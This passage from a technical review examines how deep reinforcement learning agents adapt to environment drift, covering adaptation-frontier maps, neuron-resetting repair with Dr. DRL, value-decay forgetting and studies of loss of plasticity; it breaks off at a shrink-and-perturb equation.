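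The percentages understate how well PPO did, because its adaptable region is larger. On a map of 10,000 cells, PPO adapted in about 100 cells and kept its original performance in about 55 of them. DQN adapted in about 40 and kept it in 32, and SAC adapted in about 20 and kept it in 16. Even an operator who needs the agent to work in both environments would therefore have more usable cells with PPO than with DQN or SAC.

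Biagiola and Tonella suggest that DQN and SAC forget less because they replay old experiences while they learn, whereas PPO has no replay memory. The CartPole results do not fit this explanation, because PPO usually regressed in only 5% of its adaptable region, while DQN regressed in 24%. A simpler explanation for MountainCar is that PPO adapted to environments farther from the original. Comparing regression in the environments to which all three agents adapted would help distinguish the two explanations.

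The results with more parameters give some support to the idea that distance matters. As Biagiola and Tonella added parameters in CartPole, PPO's anti-regression volume rose from 0.95 to 0.99 and then to 1.00. They propose that the adaptable environments in these larger spaces lie closer to the original one, so the agent has less to unlearn.

### Doubling the training budget

When Biagiola and Tonella doubled the fine-tuning budget for the weakest agent in each task, the effects on the two-parameter maps differed widely.

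| Algorithm and task | Change in adaptation volume | Change in anti-regression volume | Change in area with adaptation and no regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, CartPole | +47.4% | −2.6% | +44% |
| DQN, Pendulum | +43.7% | −13.0% | +25% |
| DQN, Acrobot | +24.4% | −3.8% | +20% |
| SAC, MountainCar | +23.4% | −20.5% | −2% |

The last column combines the two published changes. In CartPole, for example, 1.474 × 0.974 = 1.436, an increase of 44%. The article's text attributes the 47% increase to PPO, but its table lists it under SAC. The table is almost certainly right, because SAC had the smallest volume in CartPole and the experiment covered only the weakest agent in each task.

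Each increase in adaptation volume was more than twice the standard deviation between repeated searches. On a map with two parameters, if the region expands evenly in both directions, its area grows with the square of the frontier's distance from the original environment. An area increase of 23% to 47% therefore means the frontier moved only 11% to 21% farther away.

For SAC in MountainCar, doubling the training budget gave no overall benefit to an operator who also needs the original performance. The agent adapted to more environments but forgot the original in a larger share of them, and the area in which it could adapt without forgetting shrank slightly. The testing schedule may explain part of the extra forgetting, because each run has five tests and doubling the budget doubles the gap between them. An agent that would have passed at the first test under the old schedule now trains twice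 as long before AlphaTest can stop it.

These results show that the frontier depends on more than the agent and the task. The yellow line on a heatmap marks where the adaptation probability crosses 0.5 for one budget. If the tests take place at the same steps, a larger budget cannot lower this probability, because a run that has already passed still counts as a success. Apart from measurement error, the failed region at any longer budget can therefore be no larger than it is at half the original training.

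Haj Yahmed and colleagues used the 2022 results to sort drifted environments into "adaptable" ones, to which the agent can adapt, and "non-adaptable" ones, to which it cannot. For the second group, the results show only that one agent usually failed to adapt within half its original training time. Some environments just outside the frontier would move into the first group if that time were doubled.

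One doubling doesn't show where the growth ends. If every further doubling added 35%, the average for the first one, three more would multiply the volume by about 2.5, but if the gains fade quickly, the frontier may already be close to its final position. The 35% average may also be too high for stronger agents such as PPO in CartPole, because the experiment used the weakest agents, which may have had the most to gain from extra training.

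### No training from scratch

Biagiola and Tonella did not train new agents from scratch in the environments where fine-tuning failed, so we cannot tell from the maps whether the old weights caused the failures. Some of these environments may be infeasible.

Training new agents would have required little computation in CartPole. PPO's original training took 1.8 minutes, so three full runs from scratch in each of the roughly 18 environments where AlphaTest fine-tuned it would take less than two hours in total.

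*Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* trained agents that balanced poles of many lengths. Like the agent with the smallest CartPole volume in the 2022 study, they used SAC with continuous pushes. However, they trained on several pole lengths at once and faced no added friction, so their success cannot replace a fresh training run in each failed cell. *Contextualize Me* has benchmark versions of all four tasks and could be a starting point for broader comparisons. Its CartPole benchmark varies the pole's length from 0.2 to 2.2, which stops just short of DQN's frontier, so the range would need to be wider.

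### Cautious exploration

Biagiola and Tonella tightened clipping, PPO's limit on policy change, to 0.08 because the agent could not regain its original performance with the usual values. The tighter limit can slow adaptation considerably. If an action's probability grows by at most 8% per update, raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 takes at least 29 updates, compared with 13 at a limit of 20%. These numbers are only illustrative because clipping is not an exact cap, but if the training budget is short, the tighter limit could cause an agent to fail when it would have recovered with more updates.

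DQN's low rate of random moves probably matters most in MountainCar. The agent loses a point at every time step until the car reaches the flag or the episode ends at 200 steps. If the car never reaches the flag after a drift, every episode scores −200, and the agent cannot tell from the rewards which actions were better. It must then find a route up the hill by chance, but at a rate of 0.01 it makes only about two random moves per episode. Haj Yahmed and colleagues similarly describe the rewards in MountainCar and Acrobot as deceptive, because they discourage exploration and can trap an agent in a poor policy.

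Too little exploration is a less convincing explanation in CartPole. DQN made few random moves but tolerated the longest poles, while SAC, whose software adjusted its randomness automatically, had the smallest volume.

*Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2022) takes the opposite approach to a changed environment. Its agent predicts what it will observe and what reward it will receive, and is rewarded for exploring wherever these predictions are wrong. It therefore explores more in the parts of the environment that have changed. The paper reports that this helps agents cope with several types of change. Repeating the AlphaTest searches with such a method, or with DQN's original exploration schedule, would show how much of the failed region is due to limited exploration. More exploration might also cause more regression, but that would not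 matter to an operator who never expects the original environment to return.

### Sequences of drifts

Every fine-tuning run started from the original agent and faced a single change. A deployed system may face one change after another, and *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* describes lifelong learning as a setting where this can continue for years. The results of later changes cannot be predicted from the heatmaps, because by the second change the agent has different weights and, with DQN or SAC, a different replay memory.

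Suppose the pole grows from 0.5 to 2.5 in four steps of 0.5, and the DQN agent adapts after each step. A direct jump to 2.5 lies just outside its frontier, but an agent that can already balance a pole of length 2.0 has less left to learn, so it might reach 2.5 in stages. However, repeated fine-tuning could also leave the network less able to learn, and the agent might then fail at a length it could have reached directly.

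An experiment on this question would have to control for the total amount of training. Four stages, each with half the original training, add up to two full training runs, which is four times what the agent received for a direct jump in the 2022 study. A success at 2.5 would show a benefit of gradual change only if a direct jump with the same total number of steps still failed.

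## Can deliberate forgetting extend the boundary?

Dr. DRL, a method from Haj Yahmed and colleagues, resets the least active neurons before fine-tuning. It raised the share of repaired cases from 39% to 55%, but some or all of this gain may come from faster learning within a fixed training budget. In that case, ordinary fine-tuning could have repaired the same agents with more time.

### How Dr. DRL works

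Haj Yahmed and colleagues assume that a trained agent has learned major behaviours, which solve the core of the task, and minor ones, which it needed only to reach the required score in the original environment. In MountainCar, rocking back and forth might be a major behaviour and the exact moment of each reversal a minor one. A neuron's activation is its output, a weighted sum of its inputs passed through a simple function. The researchers attribute the major behaviours to the most active neurons and the minor ones to the least active. They expect the agent to adapt faster without the minor behaviours, since these are less likely to be useful after a drift.

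The method has five steps:

1. Before deployment, the engineer runs the trained agent on observations from its original training and records the activations of its neurons.
2. When the average return falls below the requirement, Dr. DRL ranks the neurons in each hidden layer by their recorded activations and selects the least active ones. The forget rate sets the percentage it selects.
3. It gives the selected neurons new random weights, drawn in the same way as the network's original starting weights, and multiplies them by the scale rate, a number below 1.
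4. It adjusts the settings that control exploration and, for DQN and SAC, restores the replay memory from the original training.
5. It fine-tunes the whole network in the drifted environment.

In a layer of 64 neurons, a forget rate of 50% resets 32 neurons and a rate of 10% resets 6.

The ranking uses only activations from the original environment, which may not reflect what the agent needs after a drift. For example, a neuron that responds when the cart nears the end of the track would rank low if the original agent rarely went there, even though the cart may go there often with a longer pole. Haj Yahmed and colleagues leave other ways of ranking neurons to future work. They also compared Dr. DRL only with ordinary fine-tuning, so their results do not show whether resetting the least active neurons works better than resetting the same number at random.

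### Why small weights learn slowly

Suppose an input x reaches a neuron through a weight w, and the neuron's activation reaches the output through a weight v. If the neuron passes positive sums on unchanged, the output is v·w·x. Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would change the error. If δ is the change in error per unit of output, the two gradients are

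gradient for w = δ·v·x

gradient for v = δ·w·x.

The gradient for each of a neuron's two weights depends on the size of the other weight. A scale rate of 0.1 makes both weights, and therefore both gradients, ten times smaller, so the neuron initially learns at a tenth of its normal speed. The other neurons keep their old weights and learn at full speed. Haj Yahmed and colleagues call this dual-speed healing. They avoid setting the weights to exactly zero because both gradients would then be zero and the neuron would never learn again.

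This argument assumes plain gradient descent, the rule in their equations. Adam, a training rule that many reinforcement learning programs use, divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. This would cancel much of the slowdown, so the reset neurons could relearn at close to normal speed.

Haj Yahmed and colleagues used a scale rate of 0.0001 for MountainCar and Acrobot. Neurons with such small weights have almost no effect on the output at first, so resetting them is close to deleting them. Any early benefit in these two tasks must come from removing what the neurons had learned, since they have had no time to learn anything new.

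### How much time it saved

The experiments covered CartPole, MountainCar and Acrobot, each with DQN, PPO and SAC. For each of the nine combinations, Haj Yahmed and colleagues chose six drifts of different sizes and trained ten agents with different random seeds, giving 540 pairs of an agent and a drifted environment. Using ten seeds improves on the 2022 study, in which Biagiola and Tonella tested a single agent for each algorithm in each task.

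On average, Dr. DRL needed 17.72% fewer episodes and 18.74% less time than ordinary fine-tuning. The table gives the savings for each combination, with episodes first and time second.

| Task | DQN | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 21.2% / 30.3% | 45.9% / −20.5% | 0.9% / 1.0% |
| MountainCar | 17.7% / 20.3% | 2.9% / 24.4% | 20.1% / 18.7% |
| Acrobot | 3.2% / 5.3% | 9.3% / 16.2% | 38.3% / 73.0% |

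The average time saving does not depend on the 73% result alone. The average is 16.6% without the highest and lowest of the nine values, and the median is 18.7%. But the savings vary widely, and Haj Yahmed and colleagues found a statistically significant reduction in episodes in only four of the nine combinations.

Their main example, the MountainCar repair that took ordinary fine-tuning 236 episodes and 436 seconds, is more favourable to Dr. DRL than most. Dr. DRL repaired the same DQN agent in 185 episodes and 273 seconds. It saved 37% of the time, compared with an average of 20% for DQN in MountainCar. The final scores differed by only 1.4 points.

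For PPO in CartPole, Dr. DRL needed far fewer episodes but more time, because each episode lasted about 2.2 times as long. Long episodes indicate success in CartPole, but they also give the agent more training. With the same limit on episodes, an agent that balances the pole for 150 steps at a time gets three times as much experience as one that drops it after 50. An early improvement under Dr. DRL could therefore give the agent extra training in CartPole. In MountainCar and Acrobot, a successful agent finishes its episodes sooner, so it gets less training.

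### How many more agents recovered

Haj Yahmed and colleagues sorted all the pairs by which method repaired them:

| | Ordinary fine-tuning succeeded | Ordinary fine-tuning failed |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. DRL succeeded | 35% | 20% |
| Dr. DRL failed | 4% | 41% |

The paper's abstract describes the 20% differently, stating that Dr. DRL repaired 19.63% of the drifted environments "left unsolved by vanilla CL" (ordinary fine-tuning). But the paper defines its ratios as shares of all pairs, and Dr. DRL's overall success rate of 55% is the sum of 35% and 20%. Ordinary fine-tuning failed in about 61% of all pairs, so Dr. DRL repaired about a third of those failures. If the abstract were literally correct, the pairs that only Dr. DRL repaired would make up 12% of the total, and its overall success rate would be 47%.

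The share 19.63% equals 106 out of 540, so they probably counted each agent separately in each drifted environment. The 54 combinations of algorithm, task and drift could not give this figure, because 10 out of 54 is 18.5% and 11 out of 54 is 20.4%.

The design implies that each method was run once per pair, so chance could explain some of the differences. An agent with a 50% chance of recovery under either method would recover with only one of them half the time. Chance should favour each method equally often, but about 106 pairs were repaired only by Dr. DRL and about 22 only by ordinary fine-tuning. That split is far too uneven for chance if the pairs are independent. They are not fully independent, because ten agents faced each drift, but the share of pairs repaired only by Dr. DRL was nearly the same in all three tasks, as was the share repaired only by ordinary fine-tuning, so a fluke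 is unlikely. The best estimate of the benefit is the net gain of 16 percentage points, from 39% to 55%.

Haj Yahmed and colleagues attribute the 4% to useful information that the reset destroyed. They suggest lowering the forget rate over repeated attempts, since Dr. DRL becomes ordinary fine-tuning when the rate reaches zero. This would probably recover some of the lost cases, but each attempt requires more training. A fair comparison would give ordinary fine-tuning the same number of attempts, and fine-tuning would then also repair more than 39% if some of its failures were due to chance.

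### Faster learning or a longer reach?

With a fixed budget, a method that learns faster also repairs more agents. Suppose the limit is 1,000 episodes and an agent needs 1,150 with ordinary fine-tuning. If Dr. DRL reduces that by its average of 17.72%, the agent needs about 946 episodes and recovers in time. This would count as a case that only Dr. DRL can repair, although ordinary fine-tuning would have succeeded with 150 more episodes.

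Given Dr. DRL's average saving, ordinary fine-tuning would need about 22% more episodes to match it. Extending the fine-tuning runs by this amount in the 106 cases would show how many of the repairs were due to speed. If some agents still failed after much longer runs, that would be better evidence that forgetting makes new repairs possible. Extra time would probably help in at least some cases, as it did when Biagiola and Tonella doubled the budget of their weakest agents.

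Haj Yahmed and colleagues write that Dr. DRL extends the frontier by 20% on average, but this number is a share of pairs and does not measure how far the frontier moved. Suppose ordinary fine-tuning works up to a pole length of 2.3 and all six test drifts use lengths between 2.35 and 2.45. A method that moved the frontier to 2.5, an increase of less than 9%, would raise the success rate from 0% to 100%. If the test drifts used lengths near 4.0, the same method would show no benefit. The success rates of 39% and 55% also depend on the six drifts for each combination, which the researchers chose to include both easy and hard cases.

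### Tuning and success rules

Haj Yahmed and colleagues tried five forget rates, from 10% to 50%, and five scale rates, from 0.00001 to 0.1. They chose the best values for each task, which were 50% and 0.1 for CartPole and 10% and 0.0001 for the other two. Ordinary fine-tuning has neither setting, and they did no equivalent tuning for it. They do not report whether they tuned Dr. DRL on the same drifts they used for the comparison. If they did, the results overstate how well Dr. DRL would handle a new drift. Engineers can tune the settings in a simulator before deployment, but only on drifts they anticipate.

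A fairer test would tune Dr. DRL on one set of drifts and evaluate it on another. It would also let ordinary fine-tuning try 25 combinations of settings, such as learning rates and exploration schedules. The best values for CartPole differ greatly from those for the other tasks, which suggests that the choice of values matters. Haj Yahmed and colleagues attribute the difference to task difficulty, but three tasks are too few to establish such a rule.

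The two studies' success rules for CartPole can also give opposite verdicts on the same agent. Haj Yahmed and colleagues allowed a tolerance of 20% in MountainCar and Acrobot but none in CartPole, so a repaired agent needed more than 195 points out of 200, compared with 380 out of 500 in the 2022 study. Neither rule is always stricter:

- An agent that keeps the pole up for exactly 250 steps in every episode gets the full 200 points under the later rule and passes. Under the earlier rule, it gets 250 and fails.
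- An agent that lasts 500 steps in three quarters of its episodes and 20 steps in the rest averages 380 under the earlier rule and passes. With episodes cut off at 200 steps, it averages 155 and fails.

An environment can therefore lie inside the frontier in one study and outside it in the other even if the agent behaves identically.

Haj Yahmed and colleagues also did not report how the repaired agents performed in the original environment. Regression could be worse than under ordinary fine-tuning, particularly for PPO in CartPole, where Dr. DRL reset half the neurons in each hidden layer and PPO had no replay memory to help preserve the old performance. Biagiola and Tonella's regression test could check for this with very little extra computing time.

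### Do the remaining cases need retraining or redesign?

Neither method repaired about 41% of the pairs (roughly 221 of 540). These failures are the paper's only evidence for its claim that some drifts require retraining from scratch or a redesign. Training from scratch took place only in the original environments, to produce the agents for the experiment. The paper mentions training a new policy among existing ways to handle drift but does not include it in the comparison.

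The claim also fits poorly with their definition of drift. They argue that a drifted environment is not completely new, because it shares many states and actions with the original, so the agent needs fine-tuning rather than training from scratch. The failures suggest that this is sometimes wrong, but they do not show that training from scratch would work better.

The unrepaired agents scored higher after Dr. DRL than after ordinary fine-tuning in seven of the nine combinations. The largest gain was 45.7%, for PPO in CartPole, but DQN's score in the same task was 34.9% lower. The abstract wrongly attributes gains of up to 45% to the environments that both methods solved, where the largest gain was 13.1%. The scores are averages after the repair attempt, so they do not show whether the returns had levelled off, which would suggest that more training was useless, or were still rising when the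 budget ran out.

The existing data could partly answer the question by showing whether any of the ten agents recovered from each drift. A single recovery proves that the environment is feasible and that the design can handle it, so that case would require neither a redesign nor a change to the task. The other agents' failures would then come from their starting weights, bad luck or a small budget. If the failures were instead concentrated in about 22 of the 54 combinations, with all ten agents failing in each, the drift would more likely be the cause. The published charts give only totals for each task, which cannot distinguish the two patterns.

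The natural next experiment would be to train new agents from scratch. Training ten for each of the 54 combinations would take 540 runs, as many as for each of the two repair methods. If these agents succeeded where both methods had failed, the claim about retraining would hold for that budget.

*Survival of the Fittest* (2024) makes a comparison of this kind in other tasks. It trains standard algorithms, including PPO and DQN, from scratch in modified environments, and separately continues training policies that were optimal before the change. The tasks are small grid worlds, such as crossing a frozen lake or avoiding lava, so the comparison cannot replace the missing runs in CartPole, MountainCar and Acrobot.

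Even if retraining worked, it might not be practical. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that training must start from the old model when there is little data from the changed environment, and that operators cannot always take an agent offline to retrain it.

### Forgetting outdated value estimates

Deliberate forgetting can also target an agent's predictions instead of its neurons. Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Space-sampled Value Decay*, address a problem that arises when DQN or SAC stops visiting some states. Its value estimates for those states, the returns it expects from them, can then remain outdated for a long time. Their method picks states at random and moves the estimates towards a fixed baseline b:

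Q(s, a) ← (1 − η)·Q(s, a) + η·b

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated return from action a in state s, and η is the forgetting rate. With η = 0.01, an estimate that changes only through this rule becomes, after 100 updates, a weighted average of its old value (37%) and the baseline (63%). In a neural network, the same idea becomes an extra term in the training error. The method needs no reset or drift detector.

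Störck and colleagues derive when forgetting is worthwhile. Let S be the largest possible error of the old estimate, which is its error at the last visit plus the most the true value could have changed since. Let D be the distance between the current true value and the baseline. Their upper bound on the error is lowest with complete forgetting if S is larger than D, and with no forgetting if S is smaller. For example, suppose an estimate was correct at the last visit, the true value changes by at most 0.01 per step, and the baseline is off by 20. Complete forgetting then gives the lower bound only after 2,000 steps. In practice, an agent does not know S or D, so the researchers use a forgetting rate between 0 and 1.

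They tested the method in six environments that changed during training, with ten runs each. In CartPole and MountainCar, the available force gradually decreased. In two versions of a lunar landing task and in a task about choosing a box, the rewards changed. In another balancing task, the cart became lighter. Adding the forgetting rule improved the average return of DQN or SAC in all six. The method also had the best average rank among those tested, but its lead was not statistically significant.

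PPO, without any forgetting rule, came close behind and had the highest average return in CartPole and MountainCar. Störck and colleagues attribute its strength to having no replay memory, so it does not keep learning from outdated experience. PPO also had the largest adaptation volumes in these two tasks in the 2022 study. Fine-tuning with an empty replay memory might be a simpler way for DQN and SAC to forget, but neither that study nor the Dr. DRL experiments tested it. PPO was not better in every task, however, as it failed to learn the box task and its return in the task with the lighter cart fell sharply late in training.

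The MountainCar results also show how forgetting can encourage exploration. Every step loses the agent a point, so a baseline of zero makes it overvalue unfamiliar states. When the engine became too weak for the car to reach the flag with its usual swings, the agent tried these states and learned to swing more often. It then reached the flag in nearly all the sampled runs. Ordinary DQN, by contrast, greatly overestimated the value of states near the goal. These results support the suspicion that limited exploration contributed to the small adaptation volumes in MountainCar.

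Störck and colleagues report average returns during continuous drift. These scores do not show the largest change after which an agent can still meet a fixed requirement, so they cannot locate the adaptation frontier. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) instead study how well agents remember earlier tasks. The agents learn to park in four scenarios, one after another, with the spaces at different angles. Besides PPO and SAC, the study tests Drama, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment. Biagiola and Tonella had left model-learning algorithms to future work, but four fixed scenarios are too few to map a frontier for such algorithms.

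No later study appears to have measured the adaptation frontier, with or without deliberate forgetting. AlphaTest could measure it with Dr. DRL in place of ordinary fine-tuning. Mapping PPO's frontier in CartPole would take about 54 training runs if the search needed as many as before. A second map with a doubled budget would show whether Dr. DRL and ordinary fine-tuning reach the same frontier when they have more time.

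## Why can a trained network learn a changed task worse than a fresh one?

Researchers have found many cases in which a trained agent learns a related task worse than a fresh one, even though it has skills the fresh one lacks. They call this loss of plasticity. It does not affect every kind of learner. For example, an older form of reinforcement learning, which uses a table instead of a network, can recover from any starting point.

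Tabular Q-learning keeps a separate entry for every combination of state and action. Each entry estimates the return from that action, and after every step the agent moves one entry towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·(r + γ·max Q(s′, a′))

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and α is the step size. Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that the entries converge to the correct values from any starting values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The step sizes must also shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite.

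A bad start therefore only delays learning, though the delay can be long. Each update multiplies the influence of the old value by 1 − α. Suppose α is 1/n at the nth visit to an entry, and the environment changes after N visits. After M more visits, the old estimate still makes up N/(N + M) of the new one. If the repair lasts half as long as the original training, that share is two thirds, and reducing it to 1% takes 99 times the original number of visits. An operator could record the repair as failed even though the proof guarantees that it would eventually succeed.

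Neural networks lack this guarantee. The estimates for all states depend on the same weights, so correcting one estimate also changes others. Training can also settle on a poor solution that no small change to the weights improves.

### Poor generalisation after a warm start

Earlier training can make a network perform worse even when the task stays the same. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained image classifiers on half of a dataset and then on all of it, a procedure called a warm start. They trained other networks of the same design on the whole dataset from fresh random weights. The warm-started networks fitted the training images just as well but usually classified unseen images less accurately. The table gives the percentage of unseen images that each network classified correctly, with fresh weights first and the warm start second. All these networks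 used the Adam training rule.

| Dataset | 18-layer residual network | Three-layer network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.0 / 74.4 | 39.4 / 36.1 | 33.8 / 33.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.4 / 35.0 | 11.6 / 9.9 | 10.2 / 9.9 |
| SVHN | 93.6 / 93.5 | 76.7 / 69.4 | 22.4 / 22.2 |

Logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, lost almost nothing. Its error surface is convex, so training cannot get stuck at a poor solution. Like tabular Q-learning, it can recover from a bad start.

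Even a few initial passes through half of the data reduced the final accuracy. Ash and Adams then varied the learning rate and the number of images per update. Some warm-started networks matched the fresh ones, but they did so by discarding what they had learned. Their final weights had little in common with their starting weights, and they took about as long to train as the fresh networks.

One possible cause is an imbalance between the gradients from old and new data. A warm-started network already fits the old images, so they produce small gradients, while the new images produce much larger ones. A fresh network avoids this imbalance because all the images are new to it.

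Fresh weights are not always better, however. When Ash and Adams moved networks from one dataset to another, starting from the old weights often helped if the second dataset was small, and fresh weights often did better once it was large enough. They could not predict the size at which fresh weights would become the better choice. An operator with only a few episodes from a changed environment may therefore still do better with the old weights.

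### Overfitting to early experience

In reinforcement learning, an agent's behaviour determines the data it learns from, so a poor start can do more harm than it would in image classification. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) defines primacy bias as an agent's tendency to overfit its first experiences and learn too little from later ones.

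They first produced an extreme case with a SAC agent that controlled a simulated four-legged robot. After the agent had collected 100 data points, they updated its network 100,000 times on those points alone, then resumed normal training with one update per time step. The agent had still not recovered nearly a million steps later, after about ten times as many normal updates as it had received on the first 100 data points.

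A second experiment tested whether an agent's weights or its data caused its poor performance. The agent made nine updates per time step, which is enough to cause primacy bias without special preparation, and it performed poorly. A new agent with fresh weights then started with the first agent's replay memory. It improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance, so the data had been good enough, but the first agent could not learn from them.

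This comparison separates the effect of the old weights from the effect of the old replay memory. But Nikishin and colleagues did not change the environment, so the memory never became outdated.

Another of their examples shows that poor exploration is not always the cause. In a task where an agent must swing up a pole and seldom receives a reward, one agent made no progress even though about 2% of the episodes in its memory had reached the goal, so it had failed to learn from rewards it had already found.

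### Inactive neurons

Neurons that have stopped responding are a more specific possible cause. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give each neuron a score that compares its average activation with that of its layer:

sᵢ = E|hᵢ(x)| / ((1/H) · Σₖ E|hₖ(x)|)

Here hᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i for input x, E is the average over inputs, and H is the number of neurons in the layer. A neuron is dormant if its score is at most τ, a threshold the researcher chooses. If the average activation in a layer is 0.5 and one neuron averages 0.04, its score is 0.08, so it is dormant at a threshold of 0.1 but not at 0.025.

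The share of dormant neurons rose steadily while DQN agents learned Atari games. To find out why, Sokar and colleagues trained an image classifier with fixed labels, and the number of dormant neurons fell. When they shuffled the labels during training, the number rose sharply at each shuffle. In agents that learned from a fixed set of recorded games, the number rose under normal training, where the targets come from the agent's own changing estimates, but fell when the targets stayed fixed. Changing targets therefore seem to matter more than changing inputs. Drift can change the correct value of an action, so it would make the targets move more.

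Neurons that became dormant usually stayed dormant, and removing them did not affect the agent's performance. Their dormancy may therefore go unnoticed until the agent has to learn something new.

Sokar and colleagues tested this with a DQN agent that had many dormant neurons. They trained its network and one with fresh weights to reproduce the outputs of a better agent. The fresh network kept improving, while the old one got worse throughout training and its number of dormant neurons kept increasing. Neither network had to explore, so exploration cannot explain the difference. Dormancy is a plausible explanation, but the old network may have differed from the fresh one in other ways.

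### Lower rank and larger weights

Active neurons can also be of little use if they all respond alike. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, measured this redundancy as well as dormancy. They recorded a layer's activations in a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. The matrix's singular values show how much of the activity lies in each independent direction. Their measure, stable rank, is the smallest number of directions whose singular values add up to more than 99% of the total. If the singular values are 50, 30, 19.5 and 0.5, the first three account for 99.5%, so the stable rank is 3. A layer with hundreds of neurons but a low stable rank gives the next layer few distinct signals to combine.

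They tracked these changes in a simulated ant-like robot. A PPO agent controls eight joints and earns rewards for moving forward and penalties for large actions. Every 2 million time steps, the friction between the ant's feet and the floor changes, so the agent has to adjust how it walks. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so the agent gets at least 2,000 episodes at each friction level.

The agent learned well until the first change in friction and then performed worse and worse. Adjusting Adam's settings slowed the decline. Dohare and colleagues largely prevented the decline by adding L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, either alone or with a method called continual backpropagation. Each result is an average over 100 runs.

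The collapse also occurred when friction was constant. The average return rose for about 3 million steps and then fell, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. Most neurons had become dormant, the stable rank had dropped sharply, and the weights had grown. Fresh weights would remove all three symptoms, but a new agent with the same training settings could decline the same way if it trained long enough.

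Large weights can slow learning by making each update relatively small. An update of 0.001 changes a weight of 0.1 by 1%, but a weight of 10 by only 0.01%. L2 regularisation penalises large weights, but in the task with constant friction it made them so small that the agent could not commit to good behaviour.

Dohare and colleagues observed similar declines in image classifiers. They trained each network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to distinguish two kinds of object. Well-tuned networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did little better than a network without hidden layers, and sometimes worse. In a digit-recognition problem, larger networks lost less plasticity than smaller ones. An earlier version of the study, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), found that networks lost significant plasticity with all the common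 activation functions, though the amount varied.

### Too little exploration by a confident policy

Later work on the same ant points to a different explanation. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied PPO agents that choose continuous actions. The network outputs a mean action μ, and the agent adds random noise with standard deviation σ. Training usually reduces σ as the agent becomes more confident, so it tries fewer new actions.

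A small σ makes the updates less stable too. For a single action a, the logarithm of its probability density is

log π(a|s) = −(a − μ)²/(2σ²) − log σ + constant.

The first derivative of the Gaussian log-probability with respect to μ is (a − μ)/σ². Since a − μ is typically about as large as σ, the gradient is about 1/σ. The second derivative, which measures curvature, is −1/σ². If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, the gradient grows by a factor of 10 and the curvature by a factor of 100. Plain gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the curvature, so the largest safe learning rate falls by a factor of 100, and a rate that was safe early in training can later ruin the policy.

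Grieco and colleagues prove that PPO's more complicated objective behaves similarly under certain conditions. They also checked the relationship by resetting σ to its initial value every 500 training iterations. The gradient grew slightly faster than 1/σ, and the curvature roughly as 1/σ².

They then repeated the ant experiment with 100 random seeds. The return collapsed along with σ, and the methods that had preserved plasticity also kept σ higher. To test whether σ was the cause, they trained ordinary PPO without L2 regularisation but forced σ to follow the path it had taken in the regularised runs. These agents performed about as well as the regularised ones.

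In another test, σ fell as usual, but the learning rate was reduced in proportion to σ². The smaller updates prevented the collapse but did not restore the agent's ability to adapt. Its return levelled off slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the better methods.

These results also revise the ranking in the 2024 study, in which Dohare and colleagues compared the methods while the agents were adding noise to their actions. When Grieco and colleagues switched the noise off, as operators often do at deployment, the agents with continual backpropagation received about 20% less reward than those with L2 regularisation alone. Part of continual backpropagation's original advantage may therefore have come from differences in noise.

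Grieco and colleagues conclude that σ alone can fully explain why many existing remedies work. The ant experiments support this for PPO with continuous actions, but not for all networks. DQN has no σ, and neither does the network Sokar and colleagues trained to copy another agent. The PPO agents in Biagiola and Tonella's CartPole and Pendulum experiments had no σ either, because they chose between two fixed actions. Such an agent can still become too confident. If it gives one push a probability of 99.9%, it tries the other about once in 1,000 steps.

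Researchers still do not agree on the cause. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) gives a different explanation in its title and compares several remedies on the changing-friction ant. A spectrum here is a set of numbers, such as singular values, that describes how a matrix acts in different directions. In Grieco and colleagues' mathematics, the curvature of PPO's objective becomes concentrated in a limited number of directions as σ approaches zero, which suggests a possible link between the two accounts.

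### A robot arm with a locked joint

The experiment closest to a field repair used a robot arm with seven joints. Grieco and colleagues trained agents in simulation for 5,000 iterations to move the arm's tip to a target position and orientation. They then locked the joint at the arm's base and trained the agents for another 500 iterations. Some agents simply continued training, with bonuses of different sizes for random actions. For others, they reset σ to its initial value of 1.0 once, at the start of the repair, and kept all the other weights.

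The reset agents had solved the task after 100 iterations, well ahead of the others. With the 4,096 simulated arms running in parallel, 100 iterations amount to almost 10 million time steps, so this repair would be slow on a single real robot.

The researchers also tested the repaired policies on a real arm with 50 targets. The policy with the reset averaged 0.045, while the others averaged between −0.013 and −0.009. These differences are statistically significant across targets, but the researchers tested only one trained policy per method, so the statistics don't account for variation between training runs. The simulation provides stronger evidence because it used 30 seeds.

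Fine-tuning can therefore fail because of a single number that controls exploration, even when the rest of the network is still usable. The experiment compared only different kinds of fine-tuning, so it does not show whether an agent trained from scratch with the joint locked would have done even better.

### How the remedies work

Shrink and perturb, which Ash and Adams proposed, moves a network part of the way back to a random start. In the notation of *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022), the new weights are

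θ_new = λ·θ_old + γ·θ_init

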